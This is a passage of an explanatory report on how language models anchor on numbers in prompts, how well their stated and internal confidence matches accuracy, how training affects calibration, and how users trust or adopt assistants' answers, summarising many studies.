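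### When using the number is reasonable

Repeating the anchor may be sensible when a question is about an invented quantity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gives this interpretation equal weight because the anchor was the only information in the prompt.

An assistant that knows something about the quantity should combine its own estimate with the user's figure, and there is a standard rule for how much weight the figure deserves. Suppose that both are unbiased, that their errors are independent, and that the typical size of the error (its standard deviation) is *a* for the assistant's estimate and *u* for the user's figure. The most accurate weighted average then gives the user's figure a weight of

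w = a² / (a² + u²)

In the salary example, suppose that users mention what a friend earns in the same job instead of the size of a concert crowd. The assistant's own estimate is £40,000, with a typical error of £5,000, and one friend's pay is typically £10,000 away from the going rate. The friend's salary should therefore get a weight of 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. The assistant should suggest £44,000 if the friend earns £60,000, and £36,000 if the friend earns £20,000. These are the best available answers when users mention a friend's salary. The same replies gave an index of 0.2 in the concert example, where they were errors because the size of a crowd is irrelevant to pay.

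The rule also partly justifies the behaviour reported in the findings on confidence. If the assistant's own typical error were £10,000, the friend's salary should get a weight of 0.5, so an unsure assistant should give more weight to a relevant figure. But an irrelevant figure, such as a crowd size, should get no weight however unsure the assistant is.

A tester can distinguish good use of evidence from bias by presenting the same number once as relevant and once as irrelevant. Jhang did this by attributing each anchor either to the random-number generator or to a reliable reference source, then subtracting one index from the other. The models showed no uniform pattern. The difference measures only whether a model responds to the label, because the "reliable" figures were all wrong and a model that could produce the right answer would be right to ignore them. AnchorBench, a set of tests by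 Borjigin and colleagues (2026), also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors and varies how the number enters the prompt.

Small changes in presentation can make a number look relevant. A number labelled as a score, for example, looks like someone's answer to the question the model has to answer. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports tests of six models that read images as well as text. Each model scored 700 images alongside an anchor of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and the anchors accounted for between 18% and 77% of the variation in its scores. When the anchor was worded "Score: 8/10", Qwen3-VL-4B simply copied the number. Without the word "Score", the anchors had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

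Even a relevant number can be unhelpful if the user wants an independent opinion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt included information about an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell the most, by an average of 0.71 points. The prompts differed in more than the number, so the lower ratings can't be attributed to the earlier score alone. Leaving out the earlier score is still sensible for anyone who wants a second opinion from a model.

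In a negotiation, the other side chooses the anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told models playing sellers to exploit anchoring, and found that anchoring influenced models much as it influences people. An opening price is somewhat informative about what the seller hopes to get, but a buyer's assistant has to discount it because the seller has a reason to exaggerate.

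### How an anchor changes the next words

A model writing an estimate assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and an anchor changes those probabilities. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 20 with probability 0.5, 30 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.2, so its average answer is 29. After a high anchor, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the average rises to 32. The most likely answer is still 20, so a user who sees a single reply may get the same answer as before even though the anchor changed the probabilities.

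*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured this shift in six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The questions asked what percentage of United Nations members are, for example, Asian or French-speaking countries. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. The average answer was usually higher after an anchor of 65 than after one of 10. The median rise across the models was about 7 percentage points (an index of 0.13). Other pairs of anchors, also 55 points apart, generally had a similar effect, so the models were probably not just reproducing the famous experiment's results.

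Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributes to the probability of an answer. Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts: the scene (a spinner stopping), the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the number itself. There are eight ways to include or leave out the first three parts. The number's contribution to an answer, known as its Banzhaf value, is the average change in the logarithm of that answer's probability from adding the number to each of these eight combinations. An increase of about 0.69 means the answer has become twice as likely.

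In Gemma 2B, the high anchor raised the estimates and had larger Banzhaf values than the low anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimates usually rose but the Banzhaf values often fell. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that a larger shift in the answers does not necessarily mean a larger contribution from the anchor. A simpler explanation is that the study averages the contributions over all 101 answers, so the result measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, not which ones. If a high anchor doubled the probability of the 50 highest answers and halved that of the 50 lowest, its average contribution would be about zero, even though the estimates would rise sharply.

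Researchers can also look for the anchor's influence inside the network. Huang and colleagues used causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text through a stack of 32 layers. They ran the model once normally and once with part of the input corrupted. In the corrupted run, they then restored the normal activity at one word and one layer to see how much of the original answer returned.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect only in the first half of the model's layers. The model's own judgment that the true value was higher or lower had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it arises while the model is still working out the basic meaning of the words. The result is tentative because they traced only ten questions in one small model, and chose questions on which it had already shown anchoring.

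### What reduces anchoring

Some evidence suggests that reasoning before answering reduces anchoring. In Huang and colleagues' survey, the two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions, 22% for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. However, GPT-4o, which answered without a long reasoning stage, was close at 27%, and the three models differ in many other ways. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models during negotiations. But Kraishan's closer comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning versions found no overall advantage for reasoning across six biases.

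Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two small models that answer without a reasoning stage. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model still showed anchoring.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B, two-step | Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated number | Qwen2.5-7B, two-step | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
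| Adding background facts | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Letting the model revise its answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| Having the model set a standard for its answer first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

With 60 questions of one type and 40 of the other, a change of five percentage points amounts to two or three questions, so the smaller differences mean little. Having the model first set out a standard to guide its thinking was the clearest success, halving Llama's anchoring on two-step questions. The same remedy did not help with unrelated numbers, and Qwen did noticeably worse on them. Perhaps having to reason about a question makes a model more likely to use every number in it. Fine-tuning was the only remedy that reduced the effect of unrelated numbers in both models, but it did not reduce anchoring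 on the two-step questions.

Telling a model to ignore the number does not reliably prevent anchoring. Jhang cites experiments in which the stronger GPT models of the time still anchored when told to disregard the hint or to reason step by step. The number remains in the prompt, where it can still affect the probabilities of the next words.

Another possible remedy is to ask for several estimates and average them, since people can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one. Jhang asked each model for five estimates with weights. Qwen3-8B's index for irrelevant anchors fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The request may have led Qwen3-8B to produce values other than the anchor, while gpt-oss-120b may have been recalling an answer and then had to add others. The remedy seems worth trying only on a model that already anchors strongly.

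Considering anchors on both sides is more promising. The experiments with GPT models also led the researchers to recommend collecting hints from many angles, so that no single one dominates. A user with one builder's quote could give the assistant a high and a low quote together. But the two pulls cancel only if the right answer lies about midway between the figures. If the going rate for a job is £40,000 and the prompt already mentions £60,000, adding £20,000 may correct the estimate, while adding £50,000 would leave both anchors too high.

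The surest way to keep a number from affecting a model's estimate is to ask for the estimate before mentioning the number. A user can ask about the salary in a new conversation without mentioning the friend's pay, then bring it up and see how much the assistant changes its estimate.

The second estimate has no such protection. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that a model's price recommendations can be highly sensitive to ordinary conversational pressure even when they are confident and well argued. The model's own first figure can also act as an anchor. In Gupta and colleagues' test, OLMo 2 almost always kept wrong answers that were presented as its own, which suggests that some models would stick to a bad first estimate even when the user supplies a better number. It may therefore be safer to get the two estimates in separate conversations and compare them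 oneself.

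## Overconfidence in the assistant's answers

The assistant that helped with the pub quiz gave the wrong length for the Nile without expressing any doubt. Every assistant makes mistakes, but a calibrated one expresses less confidence in the answers it is more likely to get wrong, so the user knows which ones to check.

### Three kinds of confidence

Internal confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. When a model chooses between options A and B, a researcher with access to its probabilities can see that it gave A, say, 0.8. A longer answer has many possible wordings, so the probability of the exact text means little. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, instead ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of the two permitted replies:

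confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

Stated confidence is the figure an assistant gives when asked how sure it is. The model generates this figure the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the model's internal probability for the answer.

An assistant might assign its answer a probability of 0.55, state 90% confidence when asked, and express no doubt in the original reply. Most users see neither number, only how firmly the reply is worded. "The Nile is 4,900 kilometres long" sounds more confident than "probably around 5,000 kilometres, but check". Precision also conveys confidence, as when an answer names a date rather than a season. Researchers usually measure the internal or the stated probability, because numbers are easier to check than wording.

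### How to measure calibration

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten of them, finds the gap in each group and weights it by the number of answers:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, and 70 are right. The calibration error is 20 percentage points. If it also gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 60%, and 60 are right, the error for that group is zero, and the average error across all 200 answers is 10 points.

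Calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so a high error does not by itself show overconfidence. For example, if an assistant states 90% confidence in 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points on that group. If it states 60% confidence in another 100 and 80 are right, it is underconfident by 20 points on those. The overall calibration error is 20 points, but average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, so a tester who compared only the averages would find nothing wrong.

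A low calibration error can also be of no use to the user. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that a model could attach the same confidence to every answer. If that confidence equalled the model's overall accuracy, its calibration error would be zero, but the user couldn't tell from it which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

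The result also depends on which kind of confidence the tester measures. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and asked models for their confidence in each of the four options. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a calibration error of 11 points when they used its internal probabilities, 41 when it stated a percentage, and 45 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The errors were this large partly because three of every four answers the model judged were wrong.

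### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

Pretraining tends to produce good internal calibration. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever text came next. Suppose a phrase comes next 70% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%. The average loss is 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% reduces the loss to 0.61, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this argument. It also reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not after it.

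A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may be calibrated because it spreads its probability evenly over the calendar, but any date it then writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

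Such errors are most likely for facts that the training text rarely mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Their reasoning builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) contrasts these rarely mentioned facts with regularities such as grammar, which appear often enough for a model to learn.

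OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model need not state falsehoods, because it can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Later training could teach it to do so, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score even when the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

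Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right (p) exceeds the threshold (t). A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) At the 75% threshold, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with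 an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

The rule works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Suppose its confidence is 90% but it is right 70% of the time. At the 75% threshold it will answer, because 90% confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points, but it will actually lose 0.2 on average. A tester can detect this by running the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right.

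Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers, as older versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong scoring, but they did not measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from developers' efforts to do well on tests scored this way. The same arithmetic applies more directly when a developer rewards a model for right answers during training.

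### Reward-based training and plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, using the same kind of loss as pretraining. For example, a model might see many similar questions to which the answer is A 70% of the time and B the rest, with no way to tell which are which. Imitating the right answers moves its probability of A towards 70%. If the developer instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, a model that chooses A with probability *a* has an expected reward of 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), or 0.3 + 0.4a. This is highest when *a* is 1, so training pushes the model towards always choosing A, with an internal confidence of 100% but an accuracy of 70%.

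Xie and colleagues at Amazon made this argument formally and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained three copies on the same data, one with plain fine-tuning, one with GRPO and one with DPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives averages over seven tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, using internal confidence.

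| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Plain fine-tuning removed most of the miscalibration. Calibration error also fell slightly with GRPO and DPO, so the experiment does not show that either method creates miscalibration. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues found that more reward-based training did little to correct its existing miscalibration. They attribute the slight improvement to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. They trained the copies on the same seven kinds of task that they tested, so fine-tuning might help less on unfamiliar questions.

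*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate than fine-tuned ones, but most of their confidence scores remained close to 1, much as before training. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence of harm. As models became more accurate during GRPO, their confidence became steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

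Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training. With identical plain prompts, post-training raised calibration error by an average of 13.1 points, with increases ranging from about 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 32 in Gemma 3 4B. Putting the question in chat format added another 2.7 points to the average.

This comparison can't separate the effects of rewards from those of fine-tuning, because the models had both. Fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study that blamed miscalibration mainly on instruction tuning and model-written data. A model that learns by imitation becomes well calibrated when its examples reflect how often each answer is right, but it will learn to sound confident if the examples are all confident replies. Raters' preference for confident answers can have the same effect.

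### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. They showed each model a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message along with the question. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct, and repeated this for all four options.

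Confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared to be the model's own. Across the six models, the difference averaged 15.8 points for internal probabilities, 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for the scale of words. It was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages, but 46.1 for Qwen3-30B on the scale of words. For GPT-5.2, a stronger commercial model that OpenAI has since superseded, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same three measures. The effect also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

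Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

A sensible inference may explain part of this difference. A model normally gives answers that it rates as likely, so having given an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. In the multiple-choice tests, that evidence was misleading because the researchers presented every option as the model's own answer, including three wrong ones. Even so, the inference would not justify totals of 200% or more. The two versions also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

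Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, which should have raised the model's confidence in the user's answer. But the user only presented the question "with answer" and did not claim to believe the answer, so the model had no opinion to agree with. A model could overrate its own answers and still back down when a user objects.

Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence figure reduced calibration error on MMLU by an average of 9.8 points for internal probabilities, 17.9 for percentages and 26.1 for the scale of words, without retraining. Users can do something similar by pasting the question and answer into a new conversation and asking how likely the answer is to be right. Totals well above 100% suggest the new figure will often still be too high.

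### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to contradiction

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and University College London tested when models change their answers. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and the advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The prompt showed the model's first answer in half the cases and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

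Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the model was shown its first answer and given no advice, it never changed it. Its internal confidence in the answer was 21 points too high in that condition, but almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. The model's own earlier answer contains no new evidence, so this rise in confidence is an error.

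In another test, the model had to identify which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. OLMo 2 changed wrong answers attributed to it far less often, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues' questions were harder to check.

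Contradiction had the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should therefore keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires when the advice disagreed, but 1.1 times as much when it agreed. In this example, a drop 2.58 times as large would leave the model 37% confident, so it would switch to the other answer.

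On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss. Yet when this adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%.

The two errors partly offset each other. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma switched 85% of the time if that answer was hidden but 39% if it was visible. An assistant can see its earlier replies in an ordinary conversation, so it may be too sure of an answer until someone contradicts it and then give the objection too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues found both errors in GPT-4o as well. They found that o1-preview also tended to keep an answer it could see, but they could not compare its response to advice with Bayes' rule because OpenAI did not release the model's probabilities. All these models are now out of date, and the advice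 was attributed to a model with a stated accuracy, whereas users seldom say how often they are right.

### Newer models on a narrow task

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested five leading models from mid-2026 and the older GPT-4o. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. Each model had to match the three answers to the writers' ages and sexes, and state its confidence in each match. The table gives the results for prompts with no information about where the answers came from. Random matching would be right 33% of the time.

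| Model | Right matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Accuracy ranged from 23% to 94%, but average confidence ranged only from 64% to 88%. The least accurate model was the most confident, and the most accurate one was underconfident. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in older models, which were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. People show the same pattern, but their confidence changes more with difficulty than the models' did. Any model that states about 75% confidence on every question will appear underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

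GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, but that does not mean it was more confident when it was right. Across four versions of the matching task, confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness in five of the six models. For those five, confidence was a better indicator of which model was answering than of whether the answer was right.

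The study's main weakness is that it used only three short texts on one topic. Even with repeated questions, the correlation largely depended on whether a model was more confident about one text than another. Lee also chose texts that contradict expectations. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote casually about ice hockey. Formal writing often comes from older people, so the models might be better calibrated on a more typical set of texts. The results show that recent models' stated confidence can be a very poor guide to their accuracy, but they don't show how often this happens.

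A model's explanation of its mistake did not show whether its judgement was reliable. After it was given the true ages, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, although it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models.

### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Calibrated confidence can also help software decide when to look something up. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever a model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a chosen threshold. With the original Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because the confidence scores were bunched near 0% and 100%. With the fine-tuned version, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 70%, that version looked up 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy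 gain from looking up every question.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to maths and trivia questions. Training it on the solutions supplied with a set of school maths problems cut its accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training it on its own solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. Developers could fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions after reinforcement learning to restore calibration without losing accuracy.

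Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to finish each answer with a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. It earned 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

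The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. If that chance is 70%, the model scores an average of 0.49 by stating 70% and 0.45 by stating 90%.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on factual questions before and after training. Calibration error fell from 38.3 points to 4.9, while accuracy barely changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers in which the model had more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They used GRPO, the same algorithm that left Xie and colleagues' model overconfident, so the problem is a reward that does not depend on confidence, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

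Even a well-designed reward may not correct a model's overconfidence. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open reasoning models and found that the models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of them, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the results of what it tries, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right.

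Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward mathematically identical to the one Guo and colleagues used. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve, because the model's confidence mostly moved between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Guo and colleagues, however, found that training widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Perhaps the reward worked better for them because their model was wrong about two thirds of the time, so expressing low confidence would have been rewarded more often.

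To solve this problem, Wang and colleagues developed CalibSFT, a fine-tuning stage that comes before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The targets still average 0.6, but the model also learns to give different confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question.

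Most questions were so easy or so hard for the model that 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues selected equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learned confidence from all the selected answers but learned reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not imitate mistakes. The researchers then applied five existing reinforcement learning methods. Across 16 tests, models trained with CalibSFT first had lower calibration error and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones than models trained without it, with similar accuracy.

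A confidence figure at the end of an answer comes too late to prevent a mistake in the middle. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning became doubtful. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. If the marker does not affect the answer, the model earns more points on average by using it when the chance of being right is below about 57%.

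After training, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain probably came from better formatting. The model left out the required final answer line in 41% of its replies before training and almost never afterwards.

All these methods need questions with known answers, because the developer has to tell the model when it was right. Developers can use maths problems and trivia for this, but not questions like whether a user should accept a job or confront a friend. A model that has learned to express uncertainty about arithmetic may still give personal advice without expressing any.

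## How users judge and accept the assistant's answers

An overconfident answer does less harm if users can tell that it is doubtful, so much of the harm depends on how well they judge the assistant's answers.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read only the models' explanations. Each of 301 people in the United States read explanations for 40 questions and rated the chance that the model had answered each one correctly. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions; all three models are long out of date. Of the participants, 122 read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read explanations of varying length in which the researchers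 had instructed the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's. The discrimination gap is the model's AUROC minus people's, so it measures how much worse people are than the model at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to internal confidence |
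|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people trusted the answers too much. For GPT-4o it was only 2 points. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, and people scored only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

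The choice of questions may explain some of the excess trust. The researchers wanted an even spread of the model's internal confidence, so they included unusually many questions that it was unsure about. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected the usual 85% would have been 22 points too confident without misreading anything. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored about the same on the full set of MMLU questions (51%) as on the chosen ones (50%).

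The discrimination gap probably stems more from the explanations than from the readers. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers, and the default explanations gave reasons for right and wrong answers alike. When the wording did vary, participants interpreted it sensibly, with the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure".

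However, people were more confident after reading long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they read only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not help people spot errors. AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

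To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. Among these, both gaps were smaller for all three models. This was a simulation, since no participant read a consistently honest set of explanations. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. With those cut-offs, people's AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.694. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, it was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for default explanations.

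### Adopting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when they have to give their own answer. Their experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation.

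The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For experiment 2, the figures for people with the assistant include only those who consulted it at least twice.

| Condition | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
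| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Compared with having no assistant, people in experiment 1 were 25 points more accurate when the assistant was right and 14 points less accurate when it was wrong. These averages cover all the questions, though people consulted the assistant on just over half of them. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

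The 80% figure overstates how often the assistant changed people's minds, because many would have given the same wrong answers anyway. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents, asks the assistant and reads "10 cents" counts as having followed it. The 14-point drop is better evidence of harm because it comes from a comparison with people who had no assistant. Shaw and Nave treat following a wrong answer as a sign of "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. However, they did not observe how much thought people gave to each question.

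Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their average accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%, so they were overconfident without the assistant and somewhat more so with it. In experiment 3, where they rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

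The time limit lowered accuracy in every condition. People consulted the assistant on 50% of questions with the limit and 54% without it, so the limit did not increase use of the assistant.

In the reward condition, people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Among those who consulted the assistant, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%. But accuracy without the assistant also rose by 22 points, so people working harder on the puzzles may account for much of the improvement. Shaw and Nave always combined the reward with the feedback, so their results can't show which of the two mattered.

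### Whether relying on the assistant is a bias

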